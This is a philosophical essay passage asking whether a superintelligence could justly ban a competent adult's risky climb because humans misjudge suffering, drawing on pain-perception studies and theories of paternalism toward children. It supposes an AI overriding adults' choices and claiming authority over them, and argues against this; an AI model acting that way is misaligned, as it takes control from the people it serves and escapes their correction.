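The climber's past pains therefore probably give her a rough idea of severe nerve pain. She is most likely to miss what happens when it goes on for years. A bad toothache lasts a few days, and she knows throughout that a dentist can end it. She may never have had a pain that changed how she treated her friends, or one that she expected to wake up to for the rest of her thirties. This would be a real gap in her knowledge, similar in some ways to a child's ignorance of burns. But while a child who has never been burned may not see why burns matter at all, the climber sees why nerve pain matters and may be wrong about how much. Experiments are needed to find out whether people usually make large mistakes of this sort.

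### Which gap would change the decision?

If the climber does not know how an injured nerve keeps producing pain after the wound has healed, a doctor can explain it to her. The explanation would matter to her choice only if she learned something from it about her chances or her treatment.

The climber knows the odds, and can learn how many hours a day such pain usually lasts. Its strength is more complicated, because the unpleasantness of a pain can change independently of the sensation. Soland's *Pain Intensities* cites a study in which hypnotic suggestion had this effect. If the climber knew that the sensation would be twice as strong as her worst toothache, she still would not know how much more she would mind it. But patients with such pain can tell her how much they mind it.

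A climber's ignorance of exactly what a pain is like matters mainly because it could lead her to misjudge how bad the pain is, and only a large enough mistake would change her choice. Suppose the pain would last five years and each climb carries a 1 in 200 risk of it. That averages about nine days of pain per climb. If she would accept up to thirty days of the pain, as she now imagines it, in return for the summit, the real pain would have to be more than three times as bad as she imagines to change her choice. If she would accept only ten days, an error of about 10% would be enough. She may reasonably give the worst case more weight than an average does, but under any method only some mistakes would change her choice.

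To limit a person's freedom on the grounds that she does not understand suffering, a superintelligence would have to show that she has misjudged how bad a pain is, and by enough to matter. It could know more about the pain than she does without showing this. A wine merchant knows more than his customer about how a bottle tastes, but she may still be right not to want it.

The last possible requirement to consider is giving suffering due weight. If the climber agreed that the pain was bad enough to make the climb foolish, but went anyway because her friends were already packing, she would be failing by her own standards. But her problem would be weakness of will, and more knowledge of pain might not help. If "due" weight means the weight the superintelligence thinks is right, the disagreement is again about values, not about something she doesn't know. This is easy to miss because "she doesn't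 understand suffering" can mean either that she has never felt nerve pain or that she doesn't fear it enough.

### A mind that has felt every pain but lived no life

A superintelligence that has felt everyone's pain may also fail to understand things that the climber knows well. In 1958, the philosopher Herbert Feigl imagined a Martian who can predict everything people do and say at a ceremony commemorating the armistice, but has no feelings of compassion or piety. The Martian seems to miss what is going on. A mind that had felt the pain of every mourner at the ceremony, but had never had a friend or a life in which losing one could matter, would know how the grief feels at each moment and might still not know what the grief is about.

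This would affect its judgement of how bad a pain is if the badness depends partly on what the pain means to the person who has it. Lee cites LaGuardia-LoBianco and Bloomfield, who argue that people can assess the value of pleasures and pains only relative to their context. The ache after a long race and the ache of a disease may be equally strong, but few runners would pay to be rid of the ache from a race. Lee himself thinks it is hard to deny that an experience like burning a hand is bad to some degree, whatever good comes of it. That seems right, and severe nerve pain is surely bad in any life. But it is harder to say how much it takes away from a particular life without knowing what else is in that life.

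The superintelligence might perceive much more than pain. Pearce's version takes up every first-person perspective, so it would feel the climber's longing for the summit along with her toothaches. It would understand her far better, but it would also feel why she wants to go, and could hardly dismiss that as a mistake. Even so, feeling every moment of a life may not amount to knowing what it is to live one. The climber has wanted this for twenty years, and she is choosing what to do with a body that will not be able to climb for much longer. McGinn argues in *On Not Knowing What It's Like* that people know another creature's experiences only to the extent that they have similar ones. By that standard, a mind that does not age and has no single body to risk might understand human lives rather badly, even if it knows human pain very well.

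The superintelligence could reply that it has learned what climbing means to people by reading millions of memoirs and talking to every climber alive. If so, testimony can teach someone about a part of life they have never lived, and the climber can learn about nerve pain by talking to people who have it.

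## How well do people judge suffering they are not feeling?

The climber would decide on an ordinary day, when nothing hurts. The economist George Loewenstein argues that this alone makes people judge badly, because people in a "cold" state find it extremely hard to imagine how strongly a "hot" state, such as pain, fear or hunger, would affect them. This is the hot-cold empathy gap. Experience would not close the gap permanently, because a person who had toothache last month is back in a cold state today. If the gap is large, the ignorance premise could be true of almost everyone, including people who have suffered a great deal.

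### Choosing while nothing hurts

Read and Loewenstein (1999), in *Enduring Pain for Money*, tested 82 students and staff at the University of Illinois. Most of them held a hand in ice water at 2°C for 30 seconds. A control group of about 14 people only saw the bucket and heard what the others had to do. Everyone then accepted or refused 15 offers of $1, $3 or $5 for keeping a hand in the water for between one and nine minutes. They believed the researchers would later draw one offer at random and hold them to their answer. On average, people who had felt the water accepted 4.2 offers, while the control group accepted 9.9.

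Yet both groups gave almost the same ratings of how intense and distressing the pain was or would be. The control group could apparently describe the pain about as well as the other group but still set a much lower price on it. The rating scale may have been too vague to detect a real difference in what they expected. But the result fits the ignorance premise well, because a climber who correctly says that nerve pain would be nine out of ten might still give it too little weight, as the control group may have done.

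The experiment also tested how long the lesson lasts. Some participants thought the study was about manual dexterity, so they attended to the nut and bolt rather than the cold. Of these, those who chose immediately accepted 2.6 offers, and those who chose a week later accepted 5.6. Among participants who had attended to the cold, a week made little difference (4.7 offers and 3.9). Read and Loewenstein conclude that people can remember a sensation, but that the distress of pain fades quickly. The group that seems to have forgotten most was still far more cautious than people who had never felt the water.

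When the control group chose again a week later, this time with the bucket of ice water ready, they accepted an average of 8.1 offers instead of 9.9. They accepted fewer because the pain was closer, not because they had learned anything new about ice water.

*What Constitutes Torture?* (Nordgren, McDonnell and Loewenstein, 2011) reports four experiments on how people judge interrogation methods. People feeling a mild version of the pain a method causes were more likely to call the method torture, or unethical, than people in no pain. The difference could be because people in no pain underestimate the pain, because people in pain overestimate it, or both. In a law article, McDonnell, Nordgren and Loewenstein attribute it to underestimation. They argue that people who assess interrogation methods are rarely cold, exhausted or afraid at the time, so their idea of torture is too narrow.

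People in pain are not neutral judges either. *The effect of acute pain on risky and intertemporal choice* (2017) describes an experiment in which 107 people made choices about money while painful heat was applied to their forearms. Pain made them take more risks when they stood to gain, though not when they stood to lose, and made them more likely to prefer a small sum now to a larger one later. Presumably this was not because they had learned anything about money. Read and Loewenstein cite a 1984 study in which many pregnant women who had given birth before said they did not want an anaesthetic, then changed their minds during labour. They may have forgotten how bad labour was. They may also have had good reasons for refusing that were hard to keep in mind during a contraction.

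A superintelligence that felt everyone's pain would never be free of pain. It would avoid the mistakes people make when they are comfortable, but it might constantly make the ones they make when they are in pain.

### What people remember of pain

The climber could ask someone who has had nerve pain, but that person would be relying on memory. *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment in which 32 male students completed two trials, in varying order. In the shorter trial, they held one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In the longer one, they held the other hand in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 seconds more while the water warmed by about one degree. For most of them, the extra 30 seconds still hurt, but less. When asked which trial they would rather repeat, 22 of the 32 chose the longer one,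 as did 24 of 37 in a replication.

Only six students thought the longer trial had been shorter, and nine noticed no difference. The others knew it had lasted longer, but knowing this had little to do with what they chose. One of them muttered, "The choice I made doesn't seem to make much sense." Kahneman and his colleagues agree, since they doubt that any student would have turned down a dry towel after the first 60 seconds.

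The usual explanation is the peak-end rule. People judge a past episode mainly by its worst moment and its last moment, and largely ignore how long it lasted. Redelmeier and Kahneman had already found this pattern in patients having a colonoscopy. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, but the length made no significant difference to how bad the patients later said they had been, or to the estimates of the doctor and nurse in the room.

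*Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier, Katz and Kahneman, 2003) reports a randomised trial with 682 patients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the tube resting in the rectum for up to three minutes before removing it. These patients had a less painful ending (1.7 out of ten, against 2.5) and later rated their total discomfort at 4.4, against 4.9 for the others. Over the next five years or so, 53% of them came back for another colonoscopy, compared with 48% of the others. That difference could easily be chance, although it became statistically significant once the researchers allowed for the patients' medical histories.

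So the bias is real, but its effect on these patients was small. Their memories also followed their average pain during the procedure more closely than either the peak or the end. *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?* (Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues, 2022) combined 174 results from studies of many kinds of experience. The peak and the end together predicted people's later judgements about as well as the average of the whole experience did, with a correlation of 0.58. Duration had almost no effect. *All's Bad That Ends Bad* (Müller, Witteman and colleagues, 2019) reports the same bias for anxiety in 64 women who watched a horror clip with or without a calmer ending.

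People therefore seem to remember fairly well how bad a pain was, but not how long it lasted. This could matter a great deal for nerve pain, because much of the harm comes from how long it lasts. A former patient whose pain eased gradually might remember five years of it as less bad than it was. But these experiments involve minutes of discomfort, and it isn't obvious that people misremember five years of pain in the same way. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites evidence that the peak and the end lose their influence somewhere between three and seven weeks after the event. After that, people rely more on what they know about the event in general.

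People also consider duration when they look ahead. Read and Loewenstein found that the longer an offer would keep participants' hands in the water, the less willing they were to accept it, and concluded that people neglect duration only in hindsight. The climber is looking ahead, and she knows the pain could last for years. A superintelligence with a complete record of other people's pain could correct what former patients tell her, but she would need only a few figures from that record.

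### Watching someone else in pain

Clinicians tend to rate pain lower than their patients do. In *Differences in acute pain perception between patients and physicians*, 77 emergency patients rated their pain at 7.0 out of 10 on average, and their doctors rated it at 6.3. The doctor's rating was lower than the patient's in 70% of cases and higher in 17%. Solomon's review of earlier research, *Congruence between health professionals' and patients' pain ratings*, found the same tendency, which appeared to grow with clinical experience.

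*Medical education and distrust modulate the response of insular-cingulate network* describes one popular explanation for that last finding, which is that people who see severe suffering every day revise their idea of what extreme pain is. Ordinary patients then seem to be doing fairly well by comparison. If this is right, long familiarity with pain can make someone a worse judge of it. That would weaken the superintelligence's case, since it would be more familiar with pain than any doctor.

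Some of the gap may arise because doctors and patients use the rating scale differently. Such studies also treat the patient's own rating as the correct answer, but patients do not always report their pain frankly. In *How and Why Patient Concerns Influence Pain Reporting*, two respondents describe deferring to the doctor's view of their pain, and one of them had reported less pain than he or she felt, presuming that the doctor knew better. People might defer even more to a machine reputed to perceive pain directly. Their reports would then move closer to its estimates, making it look more accurate than it was.

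Racial bias is harder to attribute to the scale. *Learning to Unveil* (Bagnis, Ceccarelli and colleagues, 2026) cites clinical studies in which staff often underestimated and undertreated Black patients' pain compared with White patients' pain. It also cites work by Hoffman and colleagues, in which medical students who believed false claims about biological differences between races tended to underestimate Black patients' pain and recommend poorer treatment. According to *Racialized disparities in pain and pain care among Belgian youth*, both White children and children from racialised groups think that Black children feel less pain, which could lead some Black people to under-report their own.

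Bagnis and her colleagues tried to correct racial bias in how 100 second-year medical students in Bologna, all of them White, judged pain. The students watched short clips of Black and White faces changing from a neutral expression to one of pain. They pressed a key when they saw pain, rated its intensity, and said how likely they would be to recommend treatment. Half then had a three-hour lesson on bias and pain before doing the task again with new faces. The lesson changed all three responses, but for Black and White faces alike. It seems to have made the students more alert to pain in general rather than closing a gap between Black and White patients. The faces were computer-blended photographs, so the ratings could not be compared with actual pain.

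This evidence counts mainly against letting somebody else, whether a doctor, a court or her sister, judge the climber's pain for her. None of it suggests that she misjudges her own pain.

### Expecting the worst

People also expect to feel worse than they do. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 people in Australia how sad and anxious they would feel over the coming week, then sent surveys to their phones nine times a day. Their forecasts of negative feeling averaged 39.7 out of 100, but their ratings in the moment averaged 23.7. When they looked back at the end of the week, their average estimate was 31.6. They were better at telling good days from bad ones. When they expected to feel worse than usual the next day, they generally did.

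The errors can be much larger with illness and disability. Many people with serious disabilities report a good quality of life, although outsiders expect it to be poor. This is often called the disability paradox. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

Either side could be wrong. The healthy might fail to imagine how people adapt, or the patients might hide their unhappiness, forget their bad hours, or have lowered their standards. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis* (2005). They gave pocket computers to 49 dialysis patients and 49 healthy people of similar age, sex, race and education. For a week, the computers beeped at random times of day, and each person then rated their mood from −2 (very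 unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant). The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the healthy people imagined being on dialysis, they predicted an average of −0.38, on the unpleasant side of the scale.

The patients did not seem to be exaggerating, because the mood they remembered at the end of the week matched what they had reported during it. The healthy people remembered their week as somewhat worse than it had been. It is harder to rule out that the patients had lowered their standards, so that they might call an afternoon "very pleasant" when a healthy person would call it only slightly so. Riis and colleagues doubt this, because in related work the gap between patients and outsiders grew when the scales had clearer definitions. Only about a third of the patients they approached agreed to take part, but those who declined and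 filled in a short questionnaire reported much the same mood (0.74) as those who took part.

Adaptation therefore looks like the better explanation for most of the gap. If, as Metzinger claims, people overlook much of their own suffering, then the patients were wrong about their moods even as they reported them, but the healthy people might have been wrong too. The patients did clearly overestimate how good their moods would be if they had never been ill. They guessed an average of 1.16, well above what healthy people reported. They seemed not to realise how much they had adapted.

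The climber might not get used to nerve pain the way the dialysis patients got used to their illness. Those patients reported hardly any more pain than the healthy group, so the study is about adapting to an illness and its routines rather than to pain. Riis and colleagues say there are undoubtedly circumstances to which people cannot adapt, and severe pain that never lets up is probably one of them. They also point out that people care about achievement and identity as well as mood. Even if the climber's mood recovered, she might still have lost the thing she most wanted to do.

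People who live with pain seem to become good at predicting it, at least over short periods. *Short-term variability of chronic musculoskeletal pain* reports that patients' predictions of the next day's pain correlated strongly with the pain they then felt.

### From a wrong estimate to a ban

Before using these findings to stop the climber, the superintelligence would have to know whether she overestimates or underestimates the suffering she risks. The ice-water experiment suggests that she takes the pain too lightly. The dialysis study suggests that she may imagine the years of illness as bleaker than they would be. She risks both, so the two errors could partly cancel out. If the second error were larger, her ignorance would be a reason to encourage her to climb. Riis and colleagues give the example of a patient who is too reluctant to have a colostomy because he overestimates how miserable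 he would be afterwards. If misjudging suffering were enough to justify taking over a person's choice, a superintelligence could order the operation, and few people who favor banning the climb would be comfortable with that.

The superintelligence would also need to know how large the climber's error is. On the earlier figures, each climb causes her about nine days of nerve pain on average. Read and Loewenstein's participants who had felt the water accepted fewer than half as many offers as those who had not. The number of accepted offers doesn't measure pain, but suppose for illustration that knowing what nerve pain was like would reduce the climber's tolerance in the same proportion. If she now thinks the summit is worth thirty days of pain, she would then think it worth about thirteen, which is still more than nine, so she would still go. If she now thinks it worth ten, she would then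 think it worth about four, and should stay at home.

The number of offers people accepted also varied so widely within each group that some people who had never felt the water were probably more cautious than some who had. A ban based on the average would therefore stop climbers who had judged the pain correctly or overestimated it, as well as those who had underestimated it.

Many of these mistakes are easy to reduce. Thirty seconds in a bucket made a large difference, and the control group grew more cautious just by facing the choice again. Others are harder to reduce. Clinical experience may make doctors worse judges, and patients did not learn how far they had adapted even after years on dialysis. But people can allow for a bias that they cannot get rid of. A driver who knows that her wing mirror makes other cars look farther away than they are can still change lanes safely. Similarly,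 healthy people can learn that dialysis patients are in fairly good spirits, even if they can't imagine being so themselves.

It matters how the correction is made. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* examines the ethics of lengthening colonoscopies so that patients remember them as less unpleasant and come back for screening. These patients might be healthier as a result, but they would be acting on a less accurate idea of the procedure than before. Telling the climber that people who have never had nerve pain tend to underrate it by half would make her idea of it more accurate. If she then doubles her estimate and still wants to go, the general tendency to underrate pain is no longer a reason to stop her.

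## Why may adults limit children, and do the reasons reach other adults?

When a four-year-old underestimates how much boiling water would hurt, parents move the pan instead of explaining the danger and letting the child choose. The argument for banning the climb assumes that a superintelligence may treat the climber the same way. Whether that is true depends on what entitles parents to move the pan.

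Ignorance of pain is rarely the whole reason adults may limit children. A six-year-old who has spent two months on a burns ward knows more about severe pain than most adults ever will, but her parents still decide when she goes to bed, whether she goes to school and whether she has another skin graft. Some adults were born unable to feel pain. They don't know what a burn feels like and often injure themselves, yet few people would think that this alone entitles someone else to run their lives.

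The legal philosopher Joel Feinberg comes closer to the ignorance premise. He argues that even a 15-year-old is too ignorant to invest in real estate voluntarily, because someone so young cannot have "a full visceral appreciation" of what an irrevocable deal means over a lifetime. Grill (2018), in *Paternalism towards Children*, objects that no person of any age could meet this standard. The climber does not meet it for nerve pain, and nobody who takes out a thirty-year mortgage meets it either.

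Philosophers have mostly justified adults' authority over children on grounds other than children's limited understanding of suffering. They have argued that children lack reason, that they lack a settled will of their own, that someone must protect the adults they will become, or simply that restriction makes children's lives go better.

### Lack of reason

John Locke gives the classic version of the argument from reason in *Of Paternal Power*, a chapter of his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). He thought reason teaches people a moral law, and that nobody is bound by a law that has not been made known to them. Small children cannot yet grasp this law, so their parents must guide them by it. He compares parental power to swaddling clothes, which age and reason loosen until they drop off.

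When Locke writes in the chapter that "he that understands for him, must will for him too", which is close to the authority premise, he is describing someone who has no understanding of his own to direct his will. He grants that merit and "excellency of parts" may raise some people above the common level, but denies that this gives them any jurisdiction over the rest. The capacity to know the law made the father free, and it makes the son free too, even if the father is still much wiser. The climber is also free by this test, however much more the superintelligence understands.

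The superintelligence could answer that there is a moral law about suffering which no human can know, so that all humans are in the position of small children on that subject. But then no adult would ever have been free to make choices about suffering, including the parents whose authority the comparison relies on. The superintelligence would also have to show that this law exists and is more than a set of facts about pain that the climber could look up. How much understanding Locke requires for freedom is a separate question, but he does not require more of it when someone more intelligent appears.

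### Lack of a will of one's own

Schapiro (1999) writes in *What is a child?* that to treat someone like a child is roughly to treat her life as not quite her own to lead. In *Childhood and Personhood*, Schapiro later distinguished two reasons for treating children this way, that they choose badly and that their choices, good or bad, are not yet fully their own. Schapiro thinks only the second reason can justify adults' authority over children to people who firmly reject paternalism among adults, because adults who choose badly keep the right to choose. For example, an injured adult may refuse life-saving treatment, and an adult who cannot read may refuse lessons.

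Schapiro gives the example of a friend with severe depression who decides to leave a job she normally enjoys. If it is ever right to trick this friend into a car and drive her somewhere else, the reason must be that the illness has taken over her judgement, so that she is no longer herself and the decision is not her own, and not just that resigning is unwise. Following Kant, Schapiro holds that a child is not yet herself, because children are still partly ruled by instinct and have not yet formed a standpoint from which to accept or reject their own desires.

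This account does very little to justify a superintelligence in limiting adults' freedom. Schapiro denies that a lack of the experience needed to weigh the truth properly is what allows adults to withhold it from children. Adults owe each other the truth even when they expect the other to weigh it badly. The climber's supposed defect is that she lacks this kind of experience. She has also wanted to make the climb for twenty years, so the choice is as much her own as any she makes.

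Godwin (2020), in *Children's Capacities and Paternalism*, doubts that Schapiro's distinction separates children from adults. Godwin cites a twenty-year study in which fewer than 10% of participants reached the stage at which people judge by principles of their own rather than by fixed social rules. If having a will of one's own requires reaching that stage, most adults don't have one, but if it only requires giving reasons for one's judgements, even quite young children have one.

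If the superintelligence adopted the higher standard, it could conclude that almost nobody's choices are really their own. That would be a different and much broader argument, since it would have nothing to do with pain and would cover marriages and careers as well as climbs. The higher standard also seems wrong. Grill imagines an adult who is absorbed by one interest after another, has no plan for his life and never reflects on who he is becoming. Few people would say that others may therefore ignore what he wants.

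### The adult a child will become

Feinberg's best-known idea about children is the right to an open future, which he calls a right held in trust. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, defines such rights as ones that children cannot yet exercise but will be able to exercise when mature. Millum, in *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future*, quotes Feinberg's example of a two-month-old baby who cannot yet walk down a pavement. Anyone who cut off the baby's legs would violate the right to do so in advance. Feinberg compares the adult in charge to a trustee, and *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that the trustee guards these rights partly against the child. For example, a parent who won't let a ten-year-old leave school is protecting the choices the child will have as an adult.

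A superintelligence might call itself the trustee of the climber's older self, who could live with years of pain. But her parents restricted her as a child for the sake of the adult she would become, and she is now that adult. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights*, an adult may take up a sport that could kill or disable her, but a child may not make choices that would limit her freedom as an adult. Feinberg agrees that respecting people's autonomy includes respecting choices that will leave them less free.

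To explain why, Millum gives the example of Amitabh, who refused to lend Bailu his pen yesterday and would refuse tomorrow, but agrees today. His consent today is enough, because respecting autonomy means respecting what autonomous people decide now. Millum argues against Feinberg that a child is not yet autonomous and so has no autonomy to respect in this sense. The climber is autonomous, so her present decision counts, whatever her older self might have preferred.

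The superintelligence could reply that the older self is almost another person. Grill notes that many 25-year-olds may be unable to understand what they will value in their sixties or eighties. But that argument would justify controlling most of what young adults do.

The open future cannot be the only reason for restricting children, because parents also restrict a terminally ill child who will not live to be an adult. In practice, the right to an open future limits parents at least as much as it empowers them. Feinberg developed it in response to a case about Amish families who wanted to take their children out of school early, and Darby asks whether it rules out circumcising boys without a medical reason. Pike (2020), in *The Trust Model of Children's Rights*, asks who grants such a trust and how anyone selects the trustee. These questions are hard to answer for parents, and they seem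 to have no good answer for a superintelligence that appointed itself.

### Better off restricted

The welfare argument for limiting children is that they tend to choose badly and adults can spare them a good deal of harm. This argument extends to other adults most easily, because it requires no sharp difference between them and children. Schrag (1977), in *The Child in the Moral Order*, imagines far-sighted people who can tell that much of what adults do is as short-sighted as a child's wish to skip school. If future happiness is the test, these people would be justified in restraining everyone else. Godwin likewise asks whether a group with better capacities than the average adult could treat ordinary adults paternalistically.

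Godwin's case of the infected foot shows how little the usual justifications help. A 12-year-old and a 42-year-old have the same infection, with a 50% chance of surviving on antibiotics and a 99% chance with amputation. Both understand the odds and would rather risk death than lose the foot. Their doctor thinks both are choosing badly, but feels bound to respect only the adult's choice. If bad choices justify interference, it is unclear why age should matter, and if they don't, the doctor needs another reason to override the child.

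Even so, the argument from welfare does not necessarily support a ban on the climb, because a ban also does harm. Grill holds that restricting children needs the same kind of justification as restricting adults, but that this justification is available more often. Children are typically less prudent, and interference harms them less because they have fewer settled plans to disrupt and are used to being told what to do. By the earlier figures, a ban would spare the climber about nine days of nerve pain on average, but it would end a twenty-year ambition. It could easily leave her worse off, even without counting the humiliation of being overruled.

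Societies also don't give authority over children to whoever would use it best. A paediatrician may know far more about sleep than a child's parents, but she cannot set the child's bedtime. In *The Rights and Duties of Childrearing* (2003), Peter Vallentyne argues that people who hold child-rearing rights must ensure that holding them is in the child's best interest. Taken strictly, this standard might allow a superintelligence to claim most of the world's children. Most people would find that alarming and would let adequate parents keep their children even if someone better were available. The comparison with parents therefore gives weak support to the idea that the best-informed party should decide.

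### Perhaps adults restrict children too much

The comparison also assumes that adults are right to limit children as they do. In the 1970s and in 1980, John Holt, Richard Farson and Howard Cohen argued that children should have all the same rights as adults. Cohen accepted that children choose less well, but thought this entitled them only to assistance they could refuse. He argued that adults hire advisers for complicated legal or financial decisions, and children could have advisers too.

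The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that a child who may ignore an adviser will do as she likes, and that a child who can tell good advice from bad doesn't need an adviser. This seems too hasty, since plenty of adults can recognise good legal advice that they could not have produced themselves. Cohen's proposal is more plausible for a fifteen-year-old than for a toddler, and more plausible still for the climber, whom the superintelligence could advise in the same way.

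Some critics add that restricting people can make them less capable, which is the very problem the restriction was meant to address, since people who never get to decide anything don't learn how. Laura Purdy replies that children need control and discipline to develop the traits that let them lead good lives later. Onora O'Neill rejects the comparison between children and oppressed groups because childhood is a stage of development that everyone goes through, not a permanent status.

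These replies are persuasive for small children, but much less so for older ones. Grill argues that from about the age of seven, most children's wills work in much the same basic way as an adult's. Feinberg, who defends paternalism towards children, thinks they acquire many or most of their adult liberties by "ten or twelve". This is a problem for the superintelligence. Adults are plainly justified in restricting a two-year-old, who is very unlike the climber, but it is far less obvious that they may forbid a sixteen-year-old, who is much more like her, to climb.

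Unequal treatment of children and adults can also be corrected by treating adults more like children or children more like adults. The philosopher Sarah Conly argues that because adults are much less rational than people used to believe, we should treat them more as we treat children. Grill instead argues that if an adult's will deserves respect despite being muddled and inconsistent, it is harder to deny respect to a child's will for being muddled too.

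### Four differences

Childhood ends, and parents were once children themselves. They answer to other people, and good parents try to make their control unnecessary. None of this seems true of a superintelligence's control over the climber, but there is a possible reply to each difference.

Limits on children end when they grow up, but a restriction can be just without being temporary. Locke held that people who never acquire enough reason must remain under the care of others, and courts still appoint guardians for some adults with severe cognitive disabilities. But Godwin points out that guardianship depends on a hearing about one person and may cover only the things that person cannot do. A ruling that covered every adult human would be very different. It would also be unfair in a way that childhood is not, because nearly everyone who obeys parents as a child later runs their own life,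 whereas humans under a superintelligence would always have to obey.

Parents were once children, so they know what it is like to be small and overruled. The superintelligence has never been human, but if it can take up human perspectives, it may know more about being four than any parent remembers. This is a good answer about knowledge, but it does not supply the common standard that Locke relies on, by which the condition that freed the parent also frees the child. The two cases also differ in kind. *Unfinished Adults and Defective Children* (Gheaus 2015) traces the view that children are unfinished adults back to Aristotle. Whatever the merits of that view, the climber is not an unfinished superintelligence in any similar sense.

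**Parents answer to others.** Teachers, relatives and courts can intervene, and grown-up children can tell their parents what they did wrong. A superintelligence could agree to answer to a human court. But if the judges can tell when it is wrong about suffering, humans understand suffering fairly well, which undermines the case for its authority. If they can't, they can check only whether it has followed its own rules and told the truth. Those checks would still be useful, as they are when a jury hears evidence from medical experts, but parents face more scrutiny than that.

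**Limits on children are meant to become unnecessary.** Kant wrote that adults should restrain a child only "that he may learn in time to use his liberty aright". On Schapiro's view, adults must earn their authority by governing children in a way that helps the children govern themselves. A superintelligence could likewise promise to prepare humans to govern themselves. It might let the climber feel thirty seconds of nerve pain, teach her what years of it do to people, and lift the ban once she understood.

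This is the most attractive version of the argument, but it conflicts with the premise that humans do not understand suffering. If lessons cannot cure that ignorance, the promise to end the ban is empty. The superintelligence might say that experience teaches what explanation can't, but then the ban should end after the thirty seconds. Adults may also refuse to be taught, as Schapiro says of adults who cannot read, so the superintelligence would have to offer the lessons rather than impose them.

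The final exam would also be a problem if the climber could pass only by deciding not to climb, because passing would just show that she agreed with her teacher. Grill describes a similar worry, raised by David Archard, about using children's later approval to justify restricting them, since the way adults treat a child may produce an adult who approves of that treatment.

### Are adult freedoms privileges?

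People sometimes argue that adults have privileges that children don't, and that a wiser being could withdraw them. The word "privileges" makes this conclusion look easier to reach than it is, because a privilege in this sense is something that one party grants to another and may take back.

In Schapiro's example, a father lets his two-year-old daughter choose her pyjamas but is ready to insist if she picks a pair that is too thin for a cold night. Even if he never insists, he is giving her the choice "as if it were a mere privilege". If he did the same with his wife, she would rightly complain that he was treating her like a child, because her freedom to wear uncomfortable pyjamas never depended on his permission.

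Adults have some privileges. A driver needs a licence and can lose it, largely because bad drivers kill other people. A national park may require a permit for the climber's route, but people don't usually think of her freedom to risk her own body as a privilege. In a passage quoted in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, Feinberg says of a reckless person's life that "it belongs to him and to no one else".

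Even if all rights are social conventions, and therefore grants, the superintelligence did not grant this one, and adults have this freedom under the convention without being tested on how well they understand pain. The right is not absolute. A government may confine a healthy adult during an epidemic, but it has to justify doing so, and she does not first have to prove that she deserves to go out. The superintelligence would likewise have to justify any limits it imposed.

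### When people applied the comparison to adults

Mill's principle of liberty protects "any member of a civilized community". In *On Liberty*, he excludes children and societies he considers still in their childhood. He writes that despotism is legitimate for "barbarians", "provided the end be their improvement". Mill worked for the East India Company for thirty-five years and did not think India was ready to govern itself. Yet Godwin notes that Mill opposed paternalism even towards adults who were "equally incapable of self-government" as children. In effect, Mill protected adults according to the society they belonged to, even when an Englishman could not manage his own life and an Indian could.

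After the First World War, the Covenant of the League of Nations applied similar reasoning to former German colonies and Ottoman territories. It described their inhabitants as "not yet able to stand by themselves" and placed them under the tutelage of "advanced nations", as "a sacred trust of civilisation". On paper, this arrangement had several of the features that make parental authority acceptable: it was meant to serve the development of the people governed, the governing powers had to report every year, and for some of the territories it was explicitly temporary. But the League did not give those people a decisive say in who would govern them, and the governing powers had interests of their own.

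English law also placed wives under their husbands' authority. In the 1760s, the jurist William Blackstone wrote that most of the legal restrictions on a wife were intended for her protection and benefit. An unmarried woman could own property and make contracts. She lost most of these powers when she married and regained them if her husband died, even if her understanding had not changed. Schapiro argues that although men had the power to restrict women, they never had the standing towards them that adults have towards children.

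All three cases involved false or self-serving judgements about who was capable. They don't refute the principle that people who cannot run their own lives may need someone to run them, because it was misapplied to people who could. But they do count directly against the principle that those who understand more may rule those who understand less. A colonial doctor might really have known more about cholera than anyone in a village. That would have been a reason to listen to him about the water, but it would not have entitled him to govern the village. In 1960, the United Nations General Assembly declared that inadequate preparedness should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence, which rejects the second principle even where the gap in knowledge is real.

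The argument for banning the climb relies on a principle much closer to the second, since the climber can run her own life and only knows less about one kind of pain. A superintelligence could fairly say that it is not a colonial power, that its knowledge is real and that it gains nothing from the ban. If so, it would avoid some of the worst features of these cases, but it would need another reason for its authority.

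It would also face a problem of evidence. Mill himself argued in *The Subjection of Women* (1869) that nobody could know what women were capable of while society kept them in their existing position. Godwin observes that adults sometimes treat a child's embarrassment at being overruled as further proof of immaturity. A superintelligence that had already classed the climber with children could likewise treat her insistence that she understands the risk as further evidence that she doesn't.

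## Can a wide gap in ability make a competent adult incompetent?

In the late 1970s, laws commonly restricted the freedom of people with mild intellectual disabilities to marry or sign contracts, supposedly for their own good. The philosopher Daniel Wikler asked what entitled people of average intelligence to impose such limits in his 1979 article "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (the standard medical term at the time). If higher intelligence alone entitles them to do so, then gifted people would seem entitled to restrict everyone of average intelligence. Almost nobody accepts that, but it is hard to see why a gap in ability should justify restrictions only when average people are the more able group.

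The same question applies to the competence premise. The climber understands pain about as well as other adults do, and she seems unfit to choose mainly when compared with a mind that understands it far better.

### Fifty, a hundred and ten thousand

On a relative model of competence, how competent people are depends on how able everyone else is. On a threshold model, people are competent at a task if they have enough ability to manage it, however able others are.

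Suppose a task takes 50 points of ability and a woman has 100. A relative model needs a rule about how wide a gap matters, so suppose it counts anyone with less than a tenth of the ablest party's points as incompetent. Among neighbours with 90 and 120 points, the woman is competent. When a mind with 10,000 points arrives, she has 1% of the highest score and becomes incompetent, although she does the task exactly as well as before. Her doctor and her member of parliament become incompetent too, and so would the new mind if another with a million points arrived.

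The relative model is reasonable in some cases. A hospital that can hire a far better surgeon may fairly stop an adequate one from operating. But a surgeon's patients have a strong interest in getting the best one available, whereas the climber is deciding about her own life.

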